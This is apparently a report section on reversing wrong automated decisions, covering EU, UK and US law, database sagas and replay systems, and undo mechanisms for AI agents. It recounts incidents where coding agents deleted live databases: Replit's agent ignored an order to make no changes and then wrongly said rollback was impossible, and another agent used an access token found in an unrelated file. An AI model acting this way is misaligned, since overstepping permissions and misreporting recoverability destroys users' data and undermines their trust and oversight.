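| California privacy regulations | An opt-out from automated decisions or, in some cases, a human appeal instead | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Correction of data and human review of some adverse decisions | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

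Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems to a clear explanation from the organisation using the system, but not to a new decision. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on listed high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that these include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules on high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether people can already rely on it.

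The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Organisations may now make fully automated decisions on most legal grounds if they provide the safeguards, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The duty to notify recipients has the same wording as in the EU, as Fieldfisher's *Article 19* shows.

California's rules let a business refuse an opt-out request if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Under the state's separate right to correction, businesses must prevent a broker's new data from overwriting a correction, which was the problem in *Proximus*. But California's privacy law largely excludes credit reports, which federal law covers.

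Colorado's statute replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new law applies when a system "materially influence[s]" a decision. Unlike Article 22, it can therefore cover decisions that a person signs. The American privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use such systems. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so people cannot sue under it when a company ignores their rights.

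### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The existing GDPR articles therefore still apply.

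The Commission wants to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on a contract to justify such a decision even if a human could have made it. This would give businesses more certainty, but the EU's data protection authorities want the text to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

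Another proposal would make it easier to refuse a data access request as abusive if the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. In their joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, support clearer rules on abuse but reject this test. Access requests have many legitimate uses. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, published on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Turki (2026) reports that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers.

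The change could also make downstream repair harder. The woman with the false default wants the lenders' names mainly so she can get a loan, and a credit bureau might call that a purpose other than data protection.

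## Compensating transactions: how software undoes work that others have used

European law can require a credit bureau to tell lenders that a reported default was false, but the lenders' refusals stand. Since the early 1970s, database engineers have worked on a similar problem: how to undo an operation after other programs have used its result. One method, compensation, adds a new operation that cancels the old one. Another, selective re-execution, goes back to the mistake and recomputes everything the mistake affected.

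### Why rollback ends at the commit

A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. To move 100 dollars between two accounts, a bank's software has to lower one balance and raise the other. A crash between the two steps would leave 100 dollars missing, so the software treats both as one transaction. It saves the old balances and, if anything goes wrong, restores them in a rollback, which leaves no trace of the attempt.

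Until a transaction ends, the database hides the transaction's unfinished results from other programs, often by locking the records. Once every operation has succeeded, the transaction commits, which makes its results permanent and visible. The database then discards the information it would have needed to roll the transaction back.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, shows what can happen if others use a result too early. One transfer pays 100 euros into an account, and a second sends 90 euros from that account to somebody else. If the first transfer fails, the account may not hold enough for the second, which then fails too. Locks prevent this domino effect by hiding the money from other transactions until the first transfer commits, but after that anyone can use it.

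Some tasks take too long for a system to hold locks until they finish. A bookshop may need days to fill an order, and it cannot lock its stock records for that long. It also depends on a bank and a courier, whose databases it cannot roll back.

### Sagas: a compensating action for every step

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long task into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step commits separately and immediately releases its locks. The programmer also writes a compensating action for each step. If the saga fails partway through, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

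Suppose a dealer sells a used car for 8,000 dollars and has it delivered.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the car off the sales list | Put it back on the list |
| 2 | Charge the buyer 8,000 dollars | Refund 8,000 dollars |
| 3 | Pay a haulier 300 dollars to deliver it | Cancel the delivery and get 250 dollars back |
| 4 | Register the car in the buyer's name | Cancel the registration |

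If the registry rejects the application in step 4, the full sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1. Step 4 needs no compensating action because it never took effect. The buyer gets a full refund, the car is for sale again, and the dealer loses 50 dollars.

Undoing the steps in reverse order prevents new errors. If the dealer put the car back on the list before cancelling the haulier, the haulier might collect a car that somebody else was buying. The system also needs a log of which steps were completed. For example, the bookshop in Colombo and Pace's survey packs the books while it charges the customer. If the charge fails, staff need to unpack the books only if they had finished packing them.

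Unlike a rollback, compensation leaves a history. The buyer's bank statement shows 8,000 dollars going out and 8,000 coming back. This is usually an advantage for a consequential decision, because anyone who later disputes the outcome can see both the mistake and its correction.

Engineers mostly use compensation when connecting the systems of different businesses, such as travel agents and airlines. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI agents.

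### What a saga does not promise

Other programs can read the result of each step before the saga has finished. While the dealer is waiting for the registry, a second customer looks for the same car, does not find it and buys one elsewhere. C1 later puts the car back on the list, but the dealer has already lost that sale. Meanwhile, the buyer's bank balance is 8,000 dollars lower, so her rent payment may bounce and the bank may charge her a fee. The dealer's software has no compensating action for either loss because it has no record of them.

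A compensating action can also fail, for example because the buyer has closed her account or the haulier's system is offline. Stopping there would leave the sale half undone, so the system has to keep trying or get help. In the bookshop example, it alerts a human operator. Some designs allow a compensating action to have its own compensating action, but Colombo and Pace think very few real cases need this.

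Some steps have no inverse. The dealer cannot unsend an email, and an agency that has told an employer about a supposed fraud cannot make the employer forget it. The agency can send a correction, but the employer may not believe it.

### Safe repetition and irreversible steps

An operation is safe to retry if it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a debt to zero is idempotent, but deducting 200 dollars from the next wage is not.

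Suppose the dealer's software sends the 8,000-dollar refund and gets no reply. The request may have been lost before reaching the bank, or the bank may have paid and its reply may have been lost. If the bank did pay, a second request would give the buyer 16,000 dollars in total. The usual solution is to attach a unique number to the refund. If the same number arrives twice, the bank repeats its first answer without paying again. Not every system offers this protection, so the software for AI agents described in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) does not blindly repeat a call whose outcome is unknown.

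Designers put irreversible steps last because no compensating action could undo them if a later step failed. For example, the dealer should hand over the keys only after the registry has accepted the new owner. If a saga contains two irreversible steps, every step after the first must be one the system can repeat until it succeeds.

The benefits agency in the invented case used the opposite order and took the woman's money before anyone had checked the debt. Refunding a deduction does not undo any late rent payment it caused.

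### A test for compensation

A saga's programmer decides what counts as undoing a step. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) proposed a stricter test that considers everyone who used the step's result.

A compensating transaction C is meant to undo an original transaction T after other transactions, together called D, have used T's results. Compensation is sound if running T, D and C leaves the database in a state that D could have produced had T never run. Colombo and Pace say that the dependent transactions must have the same outcome whether T never ran or ran and was then compensated.

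Suppose a bank mistakenly credits 500 dollars to an account holding 1,000 dollars and takes the money back a week later. Whether the reversal is sound depends on what happens during that week.

| During the week | Balance after the correction | Balance without the mistake | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer deposits 200 dollars | 1,000 + 500 + 200 − 500 = 1,200 | 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 | Yes |
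| The bank charges 10 dollars if the balance is below 1,200 | 1,000 + 500 − 0 − 500 = 1,000 | 1,000 − 10 = 990 | No |

Additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, so the customer's deposit doesn't interfere with the correction. But the fee depends on the balance when the bank checks it. The mistaken credit raised the balance above the limit, and taking back the 500 dollars does not make the bank check again.

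A loan refusal resembles the fee. Let T be the false debt, which leads to a default on the woman's credit report, and let D be the lender's decision, which refuses the loan if the report shows a default and approves it otherwise. Suppose C deletes the debt and every copy of it, including the default. The final state is then "no debt, loan refused", but without T it would have been "no debt, loan approved". The compensation therefore fails the test, although all the data are now correct.

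To pass, C would have to include a new decision on the loan. The theory allows this, since Korth and colleagues describe types of correct compensation that range from a simple undo to transactions designed for a particular application. In practice, the agency would have to write a compensating action that runs inside the lender's system, where the agency has no authority.

The test does not always require the lender to approve the loan. If the woman's income was too low, the lender would have refused her even without the default, so deleting the debt is enough.

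Engineers designed compensation to cancel one transaction without cancelling everyone else's work. This makes sense when one shopper cancels an order and the next shopper's purchase has nothing to do with it. In the loan example, this purpose conflicts with repairing the harm, because the lender's refusal is also someone else's work and the harm remains as long as the refusal stands.

Few compensating actions fully meet the strict test. The car dealer, for instance, never recovers the 50-dollar cancellation fee. Colombo and Pace describe later work that relaxes the test, requiring only that the state after compensation be equivalent to the original one by a chosen standard. A bank might ignore two extra lines on a statement but insist on the same balance. For consequential decisions, somebody has to choose which differences are acceptable, and that choice affects people's rights as well as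 the design of the software.

A compensation that passes the test can still leave losses, because the test covers only what the database records. It cannot show whether the woman would have found a better job if she had been able to buy the car.

### Replaying only what the mistake influenced

Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast compensation with selective replay (also called selective re-execution). Their examples of compensation include cancelling orders after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and offering free credit monitoring after a university's data breach. Replay instead computes the state the system should have been in, which is the state the soundness test requires.

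Warp, a system from 2011, does this for a single web application. In normal operation, it records each request that the application receives, the reply, and every database query that the request caused. It also keeps the old versions of each database row. When an administrator identifies a request that should never have happened, Warp repairs the data as follows:

1. It restores the rows that the bad request changed to their earlier values.
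2. It searches the log for other requests that may have read or changed those rows.
3. It runs those requests again in their original place in time and leaves out the bad one.
4. If they now change other rows, it looks for the requests that used those rows, and continues until it finds no more.

In the bank example, Warp would restore the balance to 1,000 dollars, skip the mistaken credit and rerun the fee check. Because the balance would now be below 1,200 dollars, the check would charge 10 dollars, leaving the correct balance of 990 dollars. A change of address that the customer made in the same week would stay in place without being rerun.

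The method also works for an administrator's mistakes, such as a wrong setting. According to *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis that covers Warp, the administrator only has to identify the request that caused the problem. If the mistake affected few requests, the repair takes a fraction of the original running time.

Removing a bad request does not help if the rule was wrong. If the agency in the invented case ran its October comparison again, the software would assign the woman's summer wages to the spring weeks a second time. The agency would first have to correct the program and get the right inputs. Robodebt's records often contained only a person's annual income, so replaying them under the lawful rule would not have shown what the person earned in each fortnight. Payroll offices also need a correct program and the right inputs when they recalculate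 past pay, as Phoenix's staff do after a late promotion.

### Aire: repair messages between separate services

Warp repairs only a single application. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, extended its approach to services that belong to different organisations. Their system, Aire, has no central coordinator, because independent organisations may not trust any single body to change their records. It also doesn't wait for every service to be online, because an attacker could then delay the repair by adding their own server to the list of affected services and keeping it offline.

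Each service that runs Aire keeps its own log and attaches an identifier to every request and reply, so that both sides can refer to the message later. If a local repair shows that the service sent something wrong, Aire sends the other service one of four messages.

| Repair message | Meaning | How it could apply to the invented debt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a request | The earlier request had the wrong content | The agency corrects the amount it sent to the collector |
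| Delete a request | The earlier request should not exist | The agency withdraws the debt from the collector altogether |
| Create a request | A request is missing from the past | The tax authority orders the 900-dollar refund it had withheld |
| Replace a reply | The earlier answer was wrong | The credit bureau sends the lender April's report without the default |

A service that adds a new request to the past must specify when the request belongs, but separate services do not share one timeline. The sender therefore places the request between two earlier messages that it exchanged with the recipient.

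The recipient repairs its own data and then sends messages to any other services its changes affect. While it replays a request, it may need an answer from another service that has not yet been repaired. Aire continues as if that service had timed out, which web applications must already be able to handle. When the real answer arrives, Aire repairs the request again.

Chandra and colleagues argue informally that this process reaches the correct state. Once the service that received the first bad message has repaired itself, its data are correct up to that moment. It can then correct the next message it sent, which makes the recipient's data correct up to a later moment, and so on until the repair reaches the present. They assume that every service is reachable and accepts the messages, and that replaying the same inputs produces the same outputs. Aire therefore records anything that could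 vary between runs.

### How Aire performed

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attack that had spread between web services in this way, so they built four. The most elaborate involved three services with about 183,000 lines of existing code in total: Askbot, a question-and-answer forum; Dpaste, a site for sharing pieces of code; and a service that lets people log in to other sites.

An administrator of the login service accidentally switched on an option that made every email check succeed. An attacker used this to register on Askbot as somebody else and posted a question that contained code. Askbot automatically copied the code to Dpaste, where another user downloaded it. Askbot also included the question in its daily email to users.

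To start the repair, the administrator used Aire to delete the request that had switched on the option. The login service then sent Askbot a corrected reply showing that the attacker's email check had failed. Askbot replayed the registration and the post, both of which now failed, and sent Dpaste a request to delete the code. The ordinary users' questions stayed in place.

In a timed version of this test, 100 ordinary users logged in, posted five questions each and looked at the list of questions. Aire had to replay 105 of the 2,196 requests Askbot received. The number was that high because the attacker had posted early, so later views of the list included the attacker's question. Repairing Askbot took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original activity.

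Replaying a request took about ten times as long as running it the first time, so repairing a mistake that influenced more than about a tenth of the requests would take longer than the original activity. Chandra and colleagues expected to make the prototype faster, but an early mistake in a central register could still influence a very large share of later requests.

The other three attacks used linked spreadsheets. In one, an administrator gave an attacker access by mistake, and a script copied this permission to two other services, where the attacker changed the data. Another began when the administrator let anyone edit the list of permissions. In the last, a script copied the corrupted data from one spreadsheet service to another. Each time, Aire removed the attacker's changes and kept those of legitimate users.

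Askbot handled 19 percent fewer requests with Aire when users were reading and 30 percent fewer when they were writing, because Aire had to keep the records needed for a repair. The logs grew by 8 to 12 gigabytes a day at full load. At that rate, the eight months between the false debt and its deletion in the invented case would produce roughly two to three terabytes of logs. Many organisations could afford to store that much, but an agency would also have to protect a very detailed record of everyone it deals with.

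### Services that are offline or refuse to cooperate

Chandra and colleagues repeated the Askbot test with Dpaste offline. The login service and Askbot still repaired themselves, which closed the security hole at once, and Dpaste deleted the code when it came back online. When the researchers left Dpaste offline permanently, Aire eventually stopped trying and notified Askbot's administrator, who would have to arrange the deletion by other means.

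A service can also refuse a repair message. Without this check, anyone able to send such messages could change what the service has already done. Aire therefore lets each application set its own rules for accepting repairs. The test applications accepted a repair only on behalf of the user who had made the original request. In one test, this user's login had expired, so the receiving service rejected the messages, and Aire kept them until the user logged in again.

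Aire cannot repair a service that does not run it, or anything the mistake spread to through that service. The existing applications needed under 100 lines of code changes, but every organisation involved has to make such changes. *Sanare Pluggable Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* describes a system that is easier to adopt because it requires no changes to an application's source code. It uses deep learning to work out which database and file operations each request caused, and its developers tested it on three open-source applications, including WordPress. If the model fails to connect an operation to the request that caused it, some of the damage may remain.

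Technology does not remove the organisational obstacle either. A lender could install Aire and still reject every request to reconsider a loan.

### Partly repaired data and effects outside the computer

While repair messages are still on their way, some services hold corrected data and others do not. To keep this from confusing other programs, Chandra and colleagues propose that a repair should look like an ordinary change that another user is making now. If a repair changes a stored value from *b* back to *a*, a program that reads it can assume that someone has just written *a*. Programs that share data already have to expect such changes.

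The rule does not suit every system. Some services issue locks that only one program may hold at a time. If a repair gives a lock to a different program while the first is still acting as its holder, both may change the same data. Services that promise a permanent version history cannot delete a bad version without breaking that promise. Chandra and colleagues suggest that such services keep the old history and start a second branch with the corrected versions. Five of the ten popular web services they examined offered some form of version history.

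A repair cannot take back what has already left the computer. Aire could not recall Askbot's daily email, so it sent the administrator the version without the attacker's question, and it notified the user who had downloaded the code. Similarly, replaying April's loan decision in June could show that the lender would have approved the loan, but the woman would still have spent two months without a car.

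Aire also cannot make anyone forget confidential data that they should not have seen. Chandra and colleagues suggest that it could at least list the requests that returned such data in the original run but not in the replay. The same comparison could help with wrong decisions, even if the software were not allowed to change anything automatically. A credit bureau could replay its reports without a false default and list every lender that would have received a different report. Each lender could then replay its own decisions and send the ones that changed to a person for review.

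### A failed workflow and a wrong decision

Sagas work best when a task fails halfway, because the failed step starts the compensation, the log of the earlier steps is only minutes old, and few other people have had time to rely on the results of those steps. A wrong decision has usually gone through without any step failing. In the invented case, every system ran as its programmers intended, so no error message started a compensation.

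The compensating actions may be gone by the time a repair is needed. Colombo and Pace explain that a system normally discards them once the whole task has succeeded, although some designs keep them for later use. Similarly, Aire's administrators eventually have to delete old logs to save space, and Aire then cannot repair anything from the period those logs covered. A year of logs would have been enough for the invented debt but not for Australia's apportioned debts, which were 19 years old on average.

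Months later, reversing each step exactly may also be the wrong aim. The agency can pay the woman 2,100 dollars at once instead of reversing six wage deductions and a withheld tax refund one by one. The lender has to make a new decision using her current income and the car's current price, and somebody with legal authority has to decide whether to compensate her for the time in between.

Such a correction is itself a long task that involves several organisations, and parts of it can fail. If the agency cannot reach the lender, it should keep the 2,100-dollar refund in place, record that the lender has not yet answered, and try again. In an ordinary saga, the system would respond to a failure by undoing the steps it had completed, but it would be absurd to take back the refund because the lender could not be reached.

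## AI agents: what can be undone after they act

A programmer who writes a saga knows its steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each one, but an AI agent chooses its steps while it works. In most agents, a large language model reads a request, picks a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. A tool can be any software the agent is allowed to use, such as an airline's booking service or a company's payment system.

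Perera and colleagues point out that a developer writing recovery code by hand would have to foresee every path an AI agent might take. The agent's tools often belong to different organisations, each with its own cancellation rules. It may also be unclear which actions the agent has completed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies a customer. If the invoicing service does not reply in time, the invoice may or may not exist. Starting again could bill the customer twice, and stopping could leave the work unfinished.

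An agent that does a task well may still be bad at cleaning up after a failure. The benchmark *UndoBench* (2026) measures the two skills separately, using 36 business workflows and 36 scenarios in which something goes wrong partway. It checks the history of the agent's actions as well as the final state of the data because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the data can look correct even when the agent has taken an extra irreversible action.

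### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the applications its users build. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

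In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online courses of DataTalks.Club, asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to remove some duplicate cloud resources. By his own account, the agent worked from an old description of his systems and ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it. He lost a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a backup that he could not see and restored it about a day later.

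In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. This also deleted the volume's own backups. While the data was missing, Crane helped his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, but the rental firms had already lost time working without it.

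In all three cases the data survived because the hosting company had a copy that the agent had not destroyed. None of the agents undid the damage themselves, and Replit's agent was wrong about what could be recovered. The owners also noticed the loss quickly, since a missing database stops an application from working. A wrong decision about a person can be harder to notice because the software keeps running.

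### Undo after checking the result

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that people check the result after an agent acts, because judging an outcome is often easier than reading code before it runs. They conceded that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The approach depends on being able to reverse a bad result, so GoEX looks for a way to undo each action the agent takes.

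GoEX first looks up an action's reversal in a stored table. If the table has no suitable entry, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this offers no guarantee, but the record should ensure that the model is "wrong at most once". Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

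The reversal has to fit the particular action as well as its type. For example, a command to delete Slack messages reverses sending one only if it specifies the right number to delete.

GoEX has two ways to undo database changes. It can hold a transaction open until the user approves the change, which guarantees a clean rollback but may make other users wait. Or it can make the change at once and rely on a reverse command written by the model. GoEX tests this command on a small imitation database.

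If an action cannot be reversed, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's access. An agent asked to send a Slack message receives the user's credentials for Slack but not for the bank. The prototype decided which credentials to release by searching the request for the name of the service. Patil and colleagues described GoEX's design but did not measure how often its reversals worked.

### Compensation from a plan or from a log

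*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents. Before the agents book a trip, for example, a language model drafts an itinerary and the user approves it. The system then turns the itinerary into a series of bookings and defines a compensating action for each, such as cancelling a hotel under the hotel's policy. If a booking fails, or a separate checking agent rejects its result, the system works out which other bookings depended on it, cancels them and replans that part of the trip.

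Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family has to cook Thanksgiving dinner for six o'clock and collect relatives from the airport. When one flight was delayed by three hours, the language model Claude 3.7, working alone, wrote a schedule that left the oven unattended and put dinner at half past six, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM stores such constraints outside the model's conversation and has small checking agents compare each new plan with them. The dinner problem tests whether a system can revise a schedule, which is easier than reversing bookings that other companies have already accepted.

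Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), built by Perera and colleagues, plans its recovery only after a failure. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate the completed steps, starting with the latest, and reports to the agent what it has undone. For example, if an agent has changed a customer's flight but cannot change the hotel, RAC restores the old flight, and the agent can see that it should not charge a change fee.

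RAC looks for compensating actions in three places:

1. the settings written by the agent's developer
2. a label that the tool's maker adds to the tool's description, for example to say that "cancel_flight" reverses "book_flight"
3. a language model, if neither of the others has supplied an answer

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and an ordinary agent on simulated customer service tasks. In airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97 percent of the time and the ordinary agent 82 percent. In telecom tasks, RAC succeeded 99 percent of the time, SagaLLM 100 percent and the ordinary agent 45 percent. Handing the case to a person also counted as success if the agent left nothing half done.

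The differences were larger when failures were unexpected. In one problem, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the problem with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every system failed all three runs. With so few runs, these results show that the problem is hard but little else.

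### Restoring a cloud service

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, and an undo agent reverses attempts that make matters worse. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR* that STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each attempted repair and that the undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken since. STRATUS then keeps the repair or returns to the checkpoint, depending on a measure of the fault's severity.

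Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS has an advantage over a travel agent because all the computers it repairs belong to the service it works for. It can also measure whether a repair has helped, while a benefits agency has no comparable way to measure whether its latest decision was unfair.

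### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays actions nobody can reverse, whereas the systems above mostly deal with actions after they have taken effect. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and reports to the agent that the message is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email and treats the whole task as final.

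A developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines of code for each tool. The adapter specifies, without input from the agent, what the tool changes, whether the change can be reversed and, if so, how.

Atomix also prevents agents from acting on outdated information. It numbers tasks in order. Suppose task 7 is changing a customer's booking when task 8, run by another agent, reads it. Task 8 cannot become final until task 7 has finished. If task 7 changed the booking, task 8 has to start again with the new data.

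Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents 30 retail tasks and made tool calls fail at random 30 percent of the time. With Atomix, the agents completed 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. They completed 16 by restoring a checkpoint and trying again, and at most two with any of the other methods, including saga compensation.

A second experiment showed what checkpoints miss. In 500 trials, an agent prepared an email that should not be sent, for example because a tool had failed or the data had changed.

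| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but only after the researchers wrote special code for email. The last row shows a risk with the adapters, since a single wrong label removed most of the protection.

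Delaying irreversible actions also has limits. If a task ends with two of them, Atomix has to release one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has taken effect. Atomix also does not judge whether an action is right. A developer can add a check before the task becomes final, but without one Atomix will send a well-formed letter demanding payment of a debt that does not exist.

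The five systems divide the work as follows.

| System | Who supplies the compensating action | What it records | When it undoes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | A language model or the developer | Pairs of actions and reversals, and whether each reversal worked | When the user asks |
| SagaLLM | A language model, before the steps run | Inputs, outputs, the model's reasoning, dependencies between steps | When a step fails or a checking agent rejects it |
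| RAC | The developer, the tool's maker or, failing both, a language model | Every tool call and its result | When retries and alternatives have failed |
| STRATUS | The undo agent, from saved states | A checkpoint and a stack of actions | When a repair makes the fault worse |
| Atomix | The developer who writes the adapter | What each task read and changed | When a task fails before it becomes final |

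### Letting a language model work out the reversal

The case for using a language model to suggest reversals is that agents may use hundreds of tools in combinations nobody has planned, and few tools come with a documented way to undo their actions. A model can read a tool's description and immediately suggest a reversal. GoEX tests some of these suggestions before relying on them.

Perera and colleagues argue against leaving recovery to the model. It can make up a reversal or supply the wrong details to a real one, and the risk grows with the length of the task. They also let SagaLLM run without a limit on an unsolvable scheduling problem, in which a machine had broken down permanently. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Even on a solvable problem, SagaLLM took nearly 11 minutes and used 250,000 tokens (the small pieces of text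 that a model processes), while RAC took 15 seconds and used 10,000 tokens.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to get it to run, so some of its poor performance may come from their version. More importantly, RAC also used a language model to identify the compensating actions in most of these tests. When the researchers paired actions with their compensating actions by hand for seven of the problems, RAC solved all seven in every run, as it had with the model's pairs.

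The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that ordinary software should keep the log and carry out the rollback in the right order. They don't settle whether a person or a model should choose the reversal, at least for tools as simple as those tested, where "cancel flight" obviously reverses "book flight". Finding out how to withdraw a debt from a collector would be much harder for a model. Even if the model makes a mistake only once, that mistake still affects the person whose case came first.

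Another weakness of RAC is that when it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing, have no reversal, and an error message each time would disrupt normal work. But under this rule, RAC also treats an irreversible payment as if it had never happened.

### An unanswered payment

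Suppose an agent sends a $600 payment for a plumber's invoice and gets no reply from the bank. A minute later, it checks the bank's list of payments and doesn't find the payment there. The agent concludes that the payment failed and sends it again. Both payments then go through, because the first had been waiting in a queue. The plumber has now received $1,200, and the agent's compensating action is to request $600 back.

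The agent checked the list of payments before it retried, but the list was empty only because the first payment had not gone through yet. A unique number on the request would have prevented the double payment, but some services delete these numbers after a set period and then treat a retry as a new request.

Zhu and colleagues built a controller that keeps track of everything that could have happened. In the plumber's case, the payment may have failed, gone through or still be on its way. The controller forbids any step that could do harm in any of these situations, however unlikely. It can then wait, look for more evidence, continue with unrelated work or hand the problem to a person.

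They tested the controller's advice on two language models, which safely completed 30 of 58 tasks with the advice and 9 with only the evidence and a prompt to use it. But in a separate test without language models, three simpler sets of rules completed 28 of 37 tasks, the same number as the full planner, so careful rules may matter more than sophisticated planning. The controller also received a complete list of possible outcomes and delays for each service, which a real agent would rarely have.

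If Zhang's more modest runtime for agents crashes during a call, it keeps the call marked as unknown when it restarts. It may request a receipt if the service provides them, but it does not treat the lack of a response as proof that the call failed.

### A replay that changes the request

A conventional program that restarts from a checkpoint normally sends the same request as before, but a language model may word it differently or change the details. Suppose an agent refunds a customer 40 dollars for a damaged lamp and then crashes. The system restores a checkpoint from just before the refund and runs the model again. This time the model requests a refund of 38 dollars, leaving out a delivery charge. Because the two requests differ, the payment service treats them as separate refunds and pays both.

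Research on a system called ACRFence found that attackers can exploit such differences (cited in Bhatia and Neuman's *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, 2026). Repeated calls are also why restoring a checkpoint sent 200 unwanted emails in the Atomix experiment.

The problem also affects repairs made much later. Aire, the system that sends repair messages between web services, assumes that a replay with the same inputs produces the same outputs. An agent's model can answer the same input differently, so this assumption fails unless the system has stored the model's answers. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) add in *Agentic Transaction* that models and prompts change over time, which makes old runs harder to reproduce.

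Suppose an agency reruns a benefit decision a year later with corrected wages and gets a different result. The difference may come from the correction, or from a new model if the supplier has replaced the old one. To tell which, the agency would have to run the old model on both the old and the corrected data, several times each if its answers vary between runs.

### A remedy that stops at the company's door

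Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an agent to rent an apartment. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application is not completed. It then deals with the letting agency's agent, which demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly detects that this exceeds what the user has permitted and stops the process, which protects the user's data but forfeits the deposit.

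Compensation would not have extended to the letting agency, even for recoverable costs. Suppose the user's agent had also authorised the agency's agent to order a 50-dollar reference check, which the agency's agent could cancel within an hour. The instruction to cancel is in the plan of the user's agent. The agency's agent received only a token, a digital permit that specifies what it may do, so it has no instruction to cancel the check when the process stops.

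Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the token to contain the compensating action. Whoever receives authority to spend money would also receive instructions for getting it back. They concede that several problems remain. Some tokens work without contacting the organisation that issued them, so it is difficult to tell every holder that a task has ended. It is also unclear which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy.

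No token can recover the deposit. For losses of this kind, Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should ask the user before it stops, since the user might choose to negotiate or share more data to avoid losing the money. This only works if the user is available to answer, and an agent working at three in the morning may have to choose by itself.

### Which actions can be reversed

Researchers name the classes of reversibility differently, but most of their schemes distinguish three situations. The invented debt provides an example of each.

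| Class | Ordinary example | In the invented case | What a system can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensable | Changing a stored address | Entering the debt in the agency's own database | Restore the earlier value |
| Partly compensable | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee | Deducting money from her wages | Return the money, but not the other losses |
| Not compensable | Sending an email | Telling her employer that she owes money | Hold the action back or ask first |

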